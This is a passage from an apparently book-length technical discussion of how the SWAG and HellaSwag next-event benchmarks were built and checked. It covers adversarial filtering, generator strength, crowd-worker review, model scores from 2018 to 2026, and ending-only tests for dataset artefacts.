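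Ending B survived only because the reserve was so small. Suppose one generated ending in a hundred outscores the gold ending. A pool of 1,023 then contains about ten such endings, enough to fill nine places. A pool of 100 contains about one, and the other eight places go to endings that the filter model scores below the gold ending. The model's accuracy would stay well above chance no matter how many rounds the builders ran.

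A drawback of a larger pool is that it is more likely to contain an ending that is a good continuation. The filter cannot distinguish good continuations from deceptive ones and favours both, which is one reason SWAG needed people to check the endings the filter had kept.

### The four filter models

SWAG's filter model combined four small models. The builders chose them to detect style, reasoning that style should not determine what happens next in a video.

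The first was a small neural network that took only numbers about the text as input. These included the lengths of the context and the ending, but most were perplexities, which measure how poorly a language model predicts a text. The builders computed perplexities for the context alone, for the ending alone, for the ending given the context and, with the backwards model, for the context given the ending. They also included the probability of the ending's last word, because the generator stopped after 25 tokens, sometimes in mid-sentence.

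The other three models took only the second sentence as input. One averaged the sentence's word vectors, ignoring word order, so it could detect a preference for certain words. Another, a convolutional network, processed runs of two to five neighbouring words and could pick up typical phrases. The last was an LSTM that received the 100 most common words unchanged and every other word only as its part of speech. It would receive "She nervously sets her fingers on the keys" as roughly "she ADVERB VERB her NOUN on the NOUN", so it could detect odd grammar but had almost no access to the meaning.

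The builders combined the outputs of the four models and trained the models together. To save computing time, they used only the perplexity model for the first 100 rounds. They measured accuracy in each round before making the swaps, so the model was always tested on wrong endings that earlier models had selected.

The model's accuracy fell from about 60% at the start of filtering to close to chance by the end. Chance is 25% when the model chooses between the right ending and three wrong ones, and 10% when it chooses between the right ending and all nine wrong ones. In the filtering for HellaSwag, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues trained and tested with three wrong endings at a time so that they could always report four-way accuracy.

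Filtering on perplexity alone did not get the accuracy that low. After the loop had lowered the perplexity model's accuracy, the four models together could still pick out many of the gold endings, and their accuracy fell substantially only once all four took part in the filtering. The team had first tried a simpler approach, removing bad candidates with perplexity rules as older sentence-completion tests had done, and found the result "still gameable". So distractors can be as predictable as real captions and still differ from them in their words and grammar.

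### How models did in 2018

Zellers and colleagues then trained a range of models on the finished questions. The strongest combined two existing systems, ESIM and ELMo. ESIM, mentioned earlier as one of the better SNLI models, compares two sentences word by word. ELMo is a language model, trained on a large amount of text, that gives each word a vector that depends on the sentence around it. These are some of the test results.

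| Who answered | What they saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | nothing | 25% |
| fastText | second sentence | 29.0% |
| LSTM with ELMo | ending only | about 43% |
| ESIM with ELMo | second sentence | 45.7% |
| LSTM with ELMo | context and ending | 50.6% |
| ESIM with ELMo | context and ending | 59.2% |
| One crowd worker | context and ending | 82.8% |
| Five crowd workers, majority vote | context and ending | 88% |

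fastText is a quick classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and short phrases. Gururangan and colleagues had used it on SNLI's hypotheses, and the builders present its much lower score of 29.0% on SWAG as a sign that few word-level cues are left. It is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the four filter models was itself a bag of words, and the loop kept replacing endings until models of that kind failed, so a low score for fastText mainly confirms that the loop worked as intended.

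Two other checks are more independent. Crowd workers removed endings after the filtering, which could have brought back a difference in length, but a rule that always chooses the shortest ending scored only 27.0%. The builders also looked for single words that predict the answer, and the clearest ones were rare. "Dotted" appeared in a gold ending 77% of the time and "similar" in a wrong one 81% of the time, but each occurred only about ten to sixteen times, after adjusting for there being three times as many wrong endings. SWAG has nothing like the thousands of false SNLI hypotheses that contain a negation.

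Matching words between the context and the ending did not help much either. A model that compared the words of the first sentence with those of the second scored about 35%. A rule based on ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, scored 26%, partly because ConceptNet had a relevant causal link for only 30.4% of the questions. ESIM trained on SNLI, with only a thin top layer fitted to SWAG, scored 36.1%, so learning to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another helped little in predicting the next event.

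In 2018 the best model scored almost 29 points below five workers on SWAG, and the gap seemed to measure missing common sense. Within months BERT closed most of it, reaching 86% on the same test set.

### Why the builders expected artefacts to remain

The 2018 results already showed that filtering had left some artefacts behind. The filter models were near chance by the end of the loop, but an LSTM with ELMo vectors could still choose the right ending 43% of the time without the context. It would get that score by identifying the right ending in about a quarter of the questions and choosing at random in the rest. The same LSTM scored only about 32% with ordinary word vectors. The improvement came from ELMo, which was trained on far more text than any of the filter models and could detect differences that they missed.

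Ordinary knowledge of the world may be enough to reject some wrong endings without the context. A person might reject the SWAG distractor "drinks from the mug in the bowl", for example, because people rarely do that in any situation. SWAG's builders left such endings in on purpose, but a model that spots one can rule it out without working out what follows from the situation described.

The SWAG paper says that subtle artefacts "likely remain" because the filter models were purely stylistic and focused mainly on the second sentence. The filter could therefore miss a distractor that didn't fit its context, such as one that introduced a person who isn't in the scene or repeated an action already completed in the first caption. A model trained on 73,000 questions can learn which kinds of mismatch the generator tends to produce.

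The filtering loop keeps endings that the filter model mistakes for the truth. If the model reads the context and has some common sense, a growing number of the endings it rates above the gold one will be good continuations, and a perfect filter model would leave only endings that are also right. A stronger filter therefore makes more work for the people who check the endings afterwards. SWAG's builders chose a weak filter, which left cues in the data that better models could later use.

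$I(\mathcal{D}, f)$ is defined for a particular kind of model, $f$, so the filtering loop shows only that models of that kind can no longer find cues in the dataset. Zellers and colleagues understood this and suggested rerunning the filter with a better generator and better filter models as the field advanced. They released their code so that others could do so.

The same limit applies to methods such as AFLite that delete whole items instead of swapping endings. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, filtered a Ukrainian judges' exam by removing the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone. Without seeing the questions, Haiku then scored 20.4% on the remaining items, while GPT-5.6, a stronger model not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

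## Matching the generator and the filter to the models under test

Zellers and colleagues released SWAG in August 2018. Only two months later, *BERT* (2018) reported 86.3% accuracy on it, less than two points below the majority vote of five crowd workers. OpenAI's GPT language model, released a few months before BERT, got 78.0%.

BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia and was not designed for this task. For SWAG, its makers added a single new vector, which turns BERT's output for a context and an ending into a score, and fine-tuned the model on the questions.

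To find out what BERT learned in this step, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, who went on to build HellaSwag, fine-tuned BERT-Large, the bigger of its two versions, on SWAG training sets of different sizes. With 64 questions it did better than the best ELMo model trained on all 73,000. It needed about 16,000 to come near human accuracy, and after that its score levelled off. A model with a lot of common sense would learn this fast, but so would one that quickly picks up patterns in SWAG's distractors. BERT lost only about 12 points without the context, which supports the second explanation.

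### Filtering SWAG again with BERT

To find out where the cues came from, the team reran adversarial filtering with BERT-Large in place of SWAG's four small filter models. They varied the learning rate at random from round to round and switched between the versions of BERT that keep and ignore capital letters. This should have made the selected endings less likely to fool only one training setup.

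HellaSwag ran adversarial filtering with BERT on two sets of candidate endings for the ActivityNet captions, the YouTube part of SWAG. SWAG's LSTM wrote one set, and GPT, fine-tuned on the captions, wrote the other. As filtering went on, BERT's accuracy on GPT's endings fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but on the LSTM's endings it stopped falling at about 75%.

BERT-Large had scored 86.7% on SWAG's validation questions, whose endings the weak filter had selected. Going by these figures, a much stronger filter lowered accuracy by about 12 points, and a better generator lowered it by another 45 or more. The comparison is rough because SWAG also contains film captions, and crowd workers checked its endings.

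Filtering couldn't fix the LSTM's endings because a filter can only choose among the endings the LSTM wrote. If nearly every LSTM ending has some mark that BERT can detect, such as an odd preposition, then the highest-scoring endings in the pool have such marks too, and swapping one ending for another changes little. More rounds don't help, because each round's BERT trains on the endings that survived the last round and learns the marks they still share.

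A rule of thumb from statistics shows how quickly a pool becomes too small. To leave a classifier nothing to find, the selected endings must have the same distribution as human ones. Someone who draws samples from one distribution and picks among them to imitate another needs roughly

$$n \approx e^{D}, \qquad D = L \cdot d$$

draws. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much less probable human endings are under the generator than under the distribution people write from. $L$ is the number of tokens in an ending and $d$ is the average gap in log-probability per token. Suppose the gap for a weak generator is 1. ActivityNet endings average 13 tokens, so the builder would need about $e^{13}$, or 440,000, candidates for each ending kept, and SWAG's pool had 1,023. If a better generator narrows the gap to 0.3, about 50 candidates are enough.

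These gaps are hypothetical, and the estimate is pessimistic because a real classifier misses many differences. But the gap is in the exponent, so improving the generator helps far more than enlarging the pool.

### HellaSwag's sources and the length of its endings

For HellaSwag, the builders therefore used the strongest generator they had, GPT, and the strongest filter model, BERT-Large. They also added 80,000 WikiHow passages to the ActivityNet captions, on subjects from making an origami owl to surviving a bank robbery. Each passage has a context of up to three sentences and a follow-up of up to three.

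GPT sampled its endings, as SWAG's generator had. For WikiHow, the builders added nucleus sampling, which at each step excludes the least likely tokens, those that together hold the last 2% of the probability. If 2% of all tokens came from that tail, about 56% of 41-token endings would contain at least one, and a classifier could learn to detect them.

The builders tried WikiHow endings of one, two and three sentences. BERT's accuracy started between 70% and 90% in all three cases, and filtering lowered it to about 40% for two sentences and about 50% for three. For one-sentence endings, the paper gives 35% in the text but "random", which would be 25%, in the chart's caption. The caption may reflect the rounds in which BERT failed to learn anything, since the text gives 35% for when the model "converges".

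Longer endings were easier for BERT to detect, as the formula suggests. With a gap of 0.3 per token, a 41-token ending needs about 220,000 candidates, compared with about 50 for a 13-token one. The builders also found fewer good candidates among the long endings, so during filtering they assigned five to each WikiHow context, rather than the nine they used for the captions.

One-sentence endings would have been the best choice if only BERT's performance mattered. But short endings are also hard for people, because they leave less room for a noticeable mistake. The two sources differ sharply in how hard their short endings are for people.

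| Source | Average ending | BERT-Large, after filtering | People, after filtering | BERT-Large, final test set | People, final test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 13 tokens | 25.5% | 60% | 51.7% | 94.0% |
| WikiHow, two sentences | 41 tokens | 41.1% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 96.5% |

After filtering, BERT did no better than chance on the captions, but people chose the gold ending only 60% of the time, presumably because many of GPT's short endings were reasonable. Several rounds of checking by crowd workers raised human accuracy to 94% but also doubled BERT's. The WikiHow items needed much less correction.

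Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues call the favourable range a "Goldilocks zone" and place it at roughly three sentences of context and two of generated text. At that length, machine-written endings are mostly nonsense to a human reader, but BERT often misclassifies them as real. One wrong ending tells drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. It is grammatical and on topic, so rejecting it requires knowing what a red light is for.

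The evidence for this zone is limited. The HellaSwag paper attributes the difference between the two sources to length, but captions and how-to articles differ in many other ways. It also reports no human accuracy for WikiHow endings of one or three sentences, so it does not show where people begin to struggle within a single source.

### The 2019 results

BERT-Large scored 47.3% on the HellaSwag test set, and people scored 95.6%. GPT scored 41.7% and BERT-Base 40.5%. ESIM with ELMo, which had led on SWAG with 59.2%, fell to 33.3%, close to fastText's 31.6%. The filtering used no ELMo model, so endings that were hard for BERT-Large were evidently hard for weaker models too.

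BERT-Large came first although the builders had filtered against it, partly because crowd workers removed wrong endings that seemed realistic, which were often the ones that had fooled BERT. The builders also trained the final model for ten passes through the data and the filter model for only three.

Each HellaSwag question belongs to a category, such as shaving or sharpening knives. The training set omits some categories, and half of the test questions come from those. BERT-Large scored 49.7% on familiar categories and 45.0% on unfamiliar ones, while people scored 95.6% and 95.7%. So some of what BERT learned in fine-tuning was tied to particular activities. A BERT-Large trained only on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag's validation questions.

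### Weaker filters, stronger models

HellaSwag tried to estimate how its questions would hold up against stronger future models. Since those models didn't exist yet, it weakened the filter instead. It rebuilt the WikiHow questions with several filter models, skipped the human checks, and tested BERT-Large on each version.

Filtering with SWAG's old set of stylistic models lowered BERT-Large's accuracy only slightly. BERT-Large scored 63% after filtering with BERT-Base, compared with 41% when it was its own filter. BERT-Large has 340 million parameters and BERT-Base has 110 million. The researchers concluded that a model three times the size of the filter would do better but would not solve the test.

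The experiment compared only one model with a bigger one of the same family, and size turned out to be a poor predictor of how later models would score. In July 2019, two months after the builders posted BERT-Large's 47.3%, RoBERTa reached 85.2%. RoBERTa is Facebook's retraining of BERT's design on more text and for longer, and its large version has about as many parameters as BERT-Large. The filter had removed the cues that BERT-Large could detect after its training, but a better-trained model of the same size could detect others.

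Always filtering with the strongest model available has drawbacks, as Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) show in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 pretrained models in turn to filter the validation sets of four existing datasets with a version of AFLite, then fine-tuned all 18 on the full training sets and tested them on the remaining items.

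Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter was applied. But the models' ranking changed from one filter to the next. Some of this is noise, since models whose scores fall within a ten-point range change rank easily. Models that shared their pretraining with the filter model also lost more than others, so a low score can simply reflect that shared pretraining.

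Phang and colleagues also found that human annotators disagreed disproportionately often on the surviving items. A strong model fails on both hard questions and badly labelled ones, so a filter keeps both. HellaSwag had a partial remedy because crowd workers could replace a doubtful distractor, whereas AFLite can only keep or delete an item.

The generator also matters when choosing a filter. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, a model that writes news articles, and tested how well classifiers could distinguish its articles from real ones. Grover itself was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best other classifiers. A filter model built on the generator may therefore find artefacts that an unrelated model of similar strength misses. HellaSwag used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them, and GPT did score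 higher than BERT-Base, a model of the same size, on the WikiHow questions (40.5% to 37.7%). HellaSwag's builders suggest that reading from left to right suits long passages. GPT may also have been slightly better at detecting its own text, or BERT-Base may have scored lower because it is closely related to the filter.

### The forecast of a billion GPU-hours

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues also estimated how much computing it would take to reach human accuracy on HellaSwag. They converted each known model's reported training time into hours on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of those hours. Extending the line to human accuracy, they estimated that it would take about a billion hours of pretraining, or more than 100,000 years, unless algorithms improved. They also warned that later models might succeed by finding spurious patterns.

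The forecast extended a trend among models that scored below 50% to a score above 95%. On a logarithmic scale, a small error in the slope becomes an error of many orders of magnitude when the trend is extended that far. The scores below come from the leaderboard that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) set up for the test set.

| Date | System | All questions | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
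| May 2019 | BERT-Large | 47.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| July 2019 | Grover-Mega | 75.4% | 64.8% | 81.2% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2% | 74.6% | 90.9% |
| March 2020 | ALUM (Microsoft) | 85.6% | 77.1% | 90.1% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 base model, ten solved examples | 95.3% | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| 2019 | People | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

Models had passed 95% before GPT-4. In October 2022, *Task Compass* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported 95.94% on another HellaSwag leaderboard, run by the Allen Institute for AI, where the previous best was 94.87%. The system combined three models based on Microsoft's DeBERTa-V3-Large, each trained further on dozens of other language datasets and then fine-tuned on HellaSwag. Each model has 567 million parameters, less than twice as many as BERT-Large. Even a single such model, fine-tuned on HellaSwag without the other datasets, got 95.1% on the validation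 questions.

Models reached human level three and a half years after the forecast, and the first to do so were small. Most of the improvement came from better pretraining, the exception the builders had allowed for in their forecast. GPT-4 may have used an amount of computing closer to the forecast, but OpenAI has not published the figure.

The leaderboard also shows that WikiHow was harder than the captions for BERT-Large but easier for RoBERTa, which scored 16 points higher on WikiHow. One explanation is that long machine-written endings contain more artefacts, which helps a model that can detect them. Another is that later models may have read some of the gold endings during pretraining, because WikiHow's articles are on the public web. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

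By 2025, models could score well without any fine-tuning on the benchmark. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters each. With log-likelihood scoring, Qwen 2.5 answered 84% of the validation questions correctly and OLMo 2 answered 87%. When the models saw all four endings and replied with a number, Qwen 2.5 scored 92% and OLMo 2 scored 86%.

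In September 2026, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues reported in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* that Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice and a probability instead of text, scored 95.5%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 94.9%, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, which has eight billion parameters, scored 82.9%. None of the three was given solved examples. People had scored 95.7% on these validation questions. Deußer and colleagues advise caution about Jev's results on old English benchmarks, because its training data are secret and its pattern of scores on MMLU suggests that it saw some MMLU questions in training. In any case, the top scores are about level with the human score, and further gains could come from guessing how flawed questions were labelled.

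### What a modern generator changes

HellaSwag's creators, like SWAG's, expected to repeat the process with better models as the field advanced. They added that the source text must be complex enough that the generator often makes mistakes, and simple enough that the filter model often misses them. GPT easily made enough mistakes in 2019 to meet the first requirement. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, annotate all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions. It marked 85.1% as having implausible wrong endings and 8.0% as having more than one correct ending.

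A stronger generator should lower the first of these figures and raise the second. In the limit, a model that continued text exactly as people do would make $D$ zero in the formula above. No classifier could beat chance, so the builder would need no filter, but every distractor would be as good a continuation as the gold ending. This problem had already appeared in 2019, when both BERT and human readers had trouble telling many of the short ActivityNet endings from the gold ones.

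A builder who uses a modern model therefore has to ask it for wrong endings, and some of the endings it writes may be correct. For *MMLU-Pro*, an expanded version of MMLU, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write six extra wrong options for each question. They then used Gemini 1.5 Pro to flag options that might be correct, and human experts reviewed those. The review found 1,953 supposedly wrong options that were correct among the questions taken from MMLU, and 17% of the finished questions have fewer than ten options. Wrong options in exam questions are usually wrong for a definite reason, whereas many different things can plausibly happen next in a video. Next-segment benchmarks would therefore probably have a higher rate of correct options labelled as wrong, and filtering would raise it further.

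Wrong endings written by a model can also share a style, as GPT-4's hypotheses for SNLI-type questions did. Having one model write everything might avoid this, because machine prose would no longer mark the distractors. *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) partly takes this approach in its Chinese counterpart to HellaSwag, for which Alibaba's Qwen-Max wrote even the contexts. Its builders then replaced 2,451 items over repeated rounds, until accuracy was comparable to that on the English original. Because they adjusted the difficulty to match, the similar scores are not evidence that models have equal common sense in the two languages.

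## Having people check the wrong endings

Adversarial filtering keeps good continuations along with deceptive ones, so paid crowd workers removed the good ones from SWAG and HellaSwag.

SWAG's workers called 33.3% of the filtered machine-written endings likely, meaning that they completed the caption in a reasonable way. If a builder drew three such endings at random, and each had an independent chance of being likely, the probability of getting at least one would be

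$$1 - (1 - 0.333)^3 \approx 0.70$$

The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because likely endings are concentrated in certain contexts. Many more endings are plausible after a man talks to a camera than after a diver leaves the board.

The question asks for the best ending, so another ending can be likely without also being right. But when workers chose the best of six endings, they picked the real caption over the five machine-written ones only 53.5% of the time.

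### SWAG: one worker for most questions

Each worker saw a context, its real ending and five endings that had survived the filter. The worker labelled every ending as likely, unlikely (ridiculous or impossible) or gibberish, and then picked the best and the second best. In the example from the instructions, someone sits on a fence, talks to the camera and points out horses. "Is shown riding a horse" is likely and the best ending, and "stands in front of a podium" is likely and second best. "Rides a horse using a hose" is unlikely, and ", the horse in a plaza field" is gibberish.

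Zellers and colleagues accepted the real caption as the gold ending if the worker put it in the top two, which happened 73.7% of the time. They then threw out the other ending in the top two and any gibberish, which left at most four distractors. When a question failed, they could replace the gibberish and the endings ranked above the caption with spare ones, and have the question checked again.

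These rules did not remove every likely ending. Workers called 33.3% of the machine-written endings likely but put only 25.2% in the top two, so at least 8% of all the machine-written endings were likely and still available as distractors.

When the worker ranked a machine-written ending first and the real caption second, the builders made an extra question with that ending as the gold ending and the remaining machine-written ones as distractors. They did this only for the training set, because the extra question shares its context with the original one. SWAG has 25,618 of these questions, over a third of its training set. Training on them made little difference to the best model the builders tested, ESIM with ELMo, which scored 58.5% with them and 59.2% without.

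The builders had several workers label the first 1,000 questions. Two workers agreed 72% of the time on whether an ending was best, second best or neither, but two workers choosing at random would agree half the time, because four of the six endings are always "neither". Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.43. For the labels likely, unlikely and gibberish, agreement was 64% and alpha 0.39. Researchers who use alpha usually want at least 0.67 before they rely on the labels, though Zellers and colleagues describe this agreement as high. After seeing these results, the builders used only one worker for each of the other 112,000 questions, and checked from time to time that workers still preferred the real captions.

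The whole set cost $23,000, or about 20 cents a question. At the median pay of $8.57 an hour, that gave a worker less than a minute and a half to read, label and rank six endings.

The builders gave workers a screening test and paid small bonuses for accuracy. They also dropped anyone who put the real caption in the top two less than 55% of the time over ten or more tasks. Random clicking would put it there 33% of the time, so this rule catches careless workers, but it can also exclude careful ones who often disagree with the captions.

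### HellaSwag: several rounds and a final cut

HellaSwag's filtered ActivityNet endings were so convincing that people found the real ending only 60% of the time. A single check would not have been enough, so Zellers and colleagues revised each question between workers. Each worker saw the real ending and five machine-written ones. They then kept the three wrong endings that workers liked least, replaced the other two, and gave the revised question to the next worker.

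They also weighted workers by their record. They estimated how often each worker's top-rated ending was the real one, and multiplied these probabilities across workers. Suppose one worker is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and they choose different endings. If each worker's remaining probability is spread evenly over the other five endings, the more reliable worker's choice gets about 80% of the combined probability and the other's about 13%.

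Workers still tended not to choose some real endings, whichever wrong endings the builders put beside them. The builders therefore ranked the contexts by how likely workers were to choose the real ending over the three wrong ones that were easiest to reject. They kept the top 25,000 contexts from ActivityNet and the top 45,000 from WikiHow.

Human accuracy on ActivityNet rose from 60% to 94%, and BERT-Large's accuracy doubled, though longer training accounts for part of BERT's gain. On WikiHow, human and model accuracy rose by only three to four points.

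The human scores come from 200 questions per source, each answered by a vote of five workers. The published 95.6% for the whole test set is an average of the two sources, weighted by size, with a margin of error of about two points. The builders seem to have calculated the scores for familiar and unfamiliar activities (95.6% and 95.7%) the same way. If so, these scores differ only because the two groups contain different proportions of the two sources, and they are not evidence that people find both groups equally easy.

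### What the selection does to the scores

Removing the wrong endings that people find realistic leaves those with flaws that people can see. Models can often detect these flaws too, so the human check restores some of the accuracy that the filter removed. Later models comprehend text better than BERT, so they presumably benefit even more from flaws that a crowd worker can spot in a minute or two.

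The human score also depends on which questions the builder keeps. Suppose half the questions in a set are clear, and people pick the gold ending 95% of the time, while the other half have two equally good endings, and people pick the gold one 50% of the time. Average accuracy is 72.5%. If the builder keeps only the questions on which two workers both choose the gold ending, 78% of the remaining questions are clear, and new workers score 85%. The score rises because the builder has removed most of the questions on which people would have disagreed, not because people have become better at predicting what happens next.

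HellaSwag's 95.6% therefore measures how well people do on questions that other people had already found easy. It is a fair ceiling for those questions, but it does not estimate how well people can predict the next step in a video or a how-to article. The 60% on unchecked ActivityNet endings is in some ways more informative about that. Claims that a model has reached human level on HellaSwag likewise apply only to the questions that people had found easy.

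Selection also explains part of the gap between people and models. The filter favoured endings that BERT got wrong, and the workers' check favoured questions that people got right. This could produce a gap even between two equally able groups, if they made different mistakes. The builders guarded against chance by having new workers answer the finished questions and by training BERT afresh. The remaining gap is a real difference between people and BERT, but it was measured on questions chosen to bring it out.

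Skipping the check would still have been worse. On the unchecked ActivityNet questions, a model with perfect common sense might have scored around 60%, because it would often have had good reason to prefer a distractor. Improving a model beyond that point could have lowered its score. The check also widened the gap between people and BERT-Large on ActivityNet from about 35 points to 42, so it helped people more than it helped the model. On WikiHow the gap stayed at about 52 points.

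Builders can show the effect of selection by publishing human accuracy before and after the check, along with the share of contexts they dropped. It also helps to separately recruit the people who provide the final human score, without screening them for agreement with the gold endings.

### Asking people for the most confusing endings

SWAG and HellaSwag had workers remove the endings that people found most convincing. The Chinese counterpart to HellaSwag in *HellaSwag-Pro* asked people for the most confusing wrong endings instead.

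Qwen-Max wrote ten endings for each context and scored each one out of ten. The builders took an ending that scored 10 as the gold ending and the five highest-scoring endings below 9 as possible distractors. They excluded endings that scored 9 to avoid having a second right ending. Annotators then chose the three most confusing of the five, which were endings that made sense in general but did not suit the context, or that a small change would make right. They could also reject a question that had no right ending or too many. They passed 12,287 of 12,960 questions, or 95%.

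In the worked example, Lili takes a cultural tour of Kyoto and watches a geisha performance. In the gold ending, she is captivated by the ritual of the tea ceremony. An ending where she shows great interest in putting on a kimono scored 9, so the threshold excluded it. The annotators kept weaker endings, such as Lili asking why geishas wear slippers and not high heels.

Distractors like that were too easy for models, so in a second stage a language model rewrote the wrong endings, and the builders kept the rewrites that misled several other models. Annotators then checked that the gold ending was right and that no other ending was. They passed only 2,451 of 5,209 questions (47%), compared with 95% in the first stage. Endings that fool models evidently cause people much more trouble than endings that a model only wrote and scored.

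Even the questions that passed may have several right endings. In the wrong endings of the final Kyoto question, Lili learns Japanese swordsmanship and archery, admires the cherry blossom and the autumn leaves, or eats local octopus balls and savoury pancakes. The swordsmanship and the food follow a geisha performance about as naturally as the tea ceremony does. The blossom ending is odd only because cherry trees flower in spring and leaves turn in autumn, which a reader can notice without the context. The score threshold applied in the first stage, so only the annotators' judgement could keep such endings out.

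The builders checked 100 questions from each stage and found that 98% and 96% followed the guidelines. But they applied the same guidelines as the annotators, so the check would miss problems that the guidelines allow.

The annotators had better working conditions than SWAG's crowd workers. All had degrees and experience with language data, and the average payment of 1.98 yuan per question covered about five minutes of work at 23 yuan an hour. However, the human scores are based on very little evidence. Three people each answered 25 questions in each language, and the builders report scores of 96.41% on the original Chinese questions and 95.56% on the English ones. Seventy-five answers per language cannot produce exactly those percentages, so the calculation must have involved something else.

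### Language models as checkers

Several benchmarks from 2026 use language models for part of the checking. *ActuBench* (2026), a set of questions for actuaries, uses one model to write three distractors and another to verify them. The verifier checks that each distractor is plausible, wrong under the question's assumptions, and based on a different misconception from the others. If the set fails, the system may try once to repair it.

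*OmniVCBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about images in cell biology, makes its wrong options from models' bad answers. Several models answer each question twelve times without seeing any options, and a judge model scores the answers. Another model rewrites those that score 2 or less to match the correct answer in length, grammar and detail while keeping the mistake, and a reviewing step selects five. Three annotators must then all approve the question, a much stricter rule than SWAG's, which used a single worker.

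Both procedures suit questions with a definite answer. A checker can explain why an actuarial calculation is wrong, but an ending in which Lili eats pancakes is wrong only if something else is clearly more likely.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tested how well model judges find flaws in multiple-choice questions. They used 19 rules from education research, including that a question must have one best answer and that its distractors must be plausible. They labelled the questions themselves because an earlier study had found that crowd workers disagree with experts a quarter of the time. The best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 82% of their 3,419 labels, while always answering "not flawed" would have matched 74%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53.

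Balepur and colleagues' judges marked 22% of MMLU-Pro questions as having more than one correct answer, compared with 10% for the original MMLU. MMLU-Pro's extra options had passed both a model's check and a review by experts. In one question, the answer to how much an element's atomic number changes is "zero", and a distractor is "does not change". Some of the 22% will be the judges' mistakes, but errors like this one clearly got past both checks.

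Repairing flawed questions automatically is harder than finding them. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to fix the writing errors in questions from another benchmark, TruthfulQA. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced a new error in more than half of the questions.

Using a model to check next-segment distractors also biases which ones are kept. A model about as strong as the filter model will tend to reject the endings the filter has just selected, because both models rate them as plausible. A much stronger model will keep distractors it can rule out, so it and similar models will score very well on the finished test. Human checkers raise human scores in the same way, but this does less harm because the test is supposed to be one that people can pass.

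Using models to choose which questions people review is safer. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tested this on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, including HellaSwag. They replaced every distractor with the name of a city, which should make the right answer obvious, and flagged questions that three small models still got wrong for human review. In a next-segment benchmark, this can reveal a gold ending that is garbled or doesn't follow from the context, but not a second right ending, because a city name will have replaced it.

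## Testing whether models can choose the ending without the context

The people who checked SWAG and HellaSwag always read the context first, so their answers cannot show whether a question can be answered without it. Researchers test this by hiding the context from a model and having it choose among the endings. If nothing in the endings gives the answer away, the model should score about 25%.

A researcher can train a new model on endings without contexts, or compare the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to each ending on its own. Related tests replace the context with filler text, shuffle the words of the endings, or train a model on one dataset and test it on another. Models score far above chance in most of these tests, though a high score does not always mean the endings are faulty.

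### Training a model on the endings alone

In the first version, the researcher deletes the context from every training and test question and trains a classifier in the usual way. The classifier can learn any regular difference between gold endings and distractors. Zellers and colleagues did this with BERT-Large on SWAG. Its accuracy fell from 86.7% with the context to 74.8% without it, still almost 16 points higher than the best model in the original SWAG tests scored with the context.

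Trichelair and colleagues ran the same test with BERT and got lower scores, 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it, but nearly the same gap. They noticed that distractors that survived the filter still contained repeated words and other signs of machine writing. In one question, someone is lifting a piñata, and the next sentence begins "The pinata". The endings are "drops from the swings", "bounces bigger than a third", "slumps across his shoulder back" and "falls on the ground". A reader can reject the second and third endings without seeing the first sentence. Trichelair and colleagues concluded that SWAG may be a poor test of common sense, but they also took the 11 points BERT gained from the context as a sign of some understanding.

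To find out what BERT was relying on, Zellers and colleagues shuffled the words in each ending, so that "begins shaving his face" might become "face begins his shaving". BERT's accuracy fell by less than 10 points when it was trained and tested on shuffled endings with the context. Without the context, it scored 60.4% on shuffled endings, the same as answering 47% of the questions correctly and guessing the rest.

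Shuffling an ending's words removes its grammar, so gold endings and distractors must have differed in their words or their length. SWAG's bag-of-words filter model and fastText had not detected these differences, but BERT, which was trained on far more text than either, did.

HellaSwag's builders had filtered against BERT-Large, but other models could still use cues in the endings. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) trained T5-Large, a smaller version of the Google model that Krishna and colleagues used, on the endings without the contexts. It scored 72.1%, while BERT-Large had scored 46.7% on the validation questions with the contexts.

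T5 did not use such cues on every benchmark. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it did about as well without the questions as always picking the most common answer letter. Balepur and colleagues also studied MMLU, and point out that of the three, only HellaSwag pairs human-written right answers with machine-written wrong ones.

### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

SWAG and HellaSwag have the same task and share a source of captions, so a model that learned from one what tends to happen next should do reasonably well on the other. Zellers and colleagues trained BERT-Large on each dataset and tested it on both, leaving out any validation captions that appeared in either training set.

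The model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, 12 points lower than the model trained on HellaSwag itself. On the WikiHow questions it scored 28%, barely better than guessing. The model trained on HellaSwag scored 15 points lower on SWAG than the model trained on SWAG. It still scored 69% on SWAG's film captions, though HellaSwag contains none.

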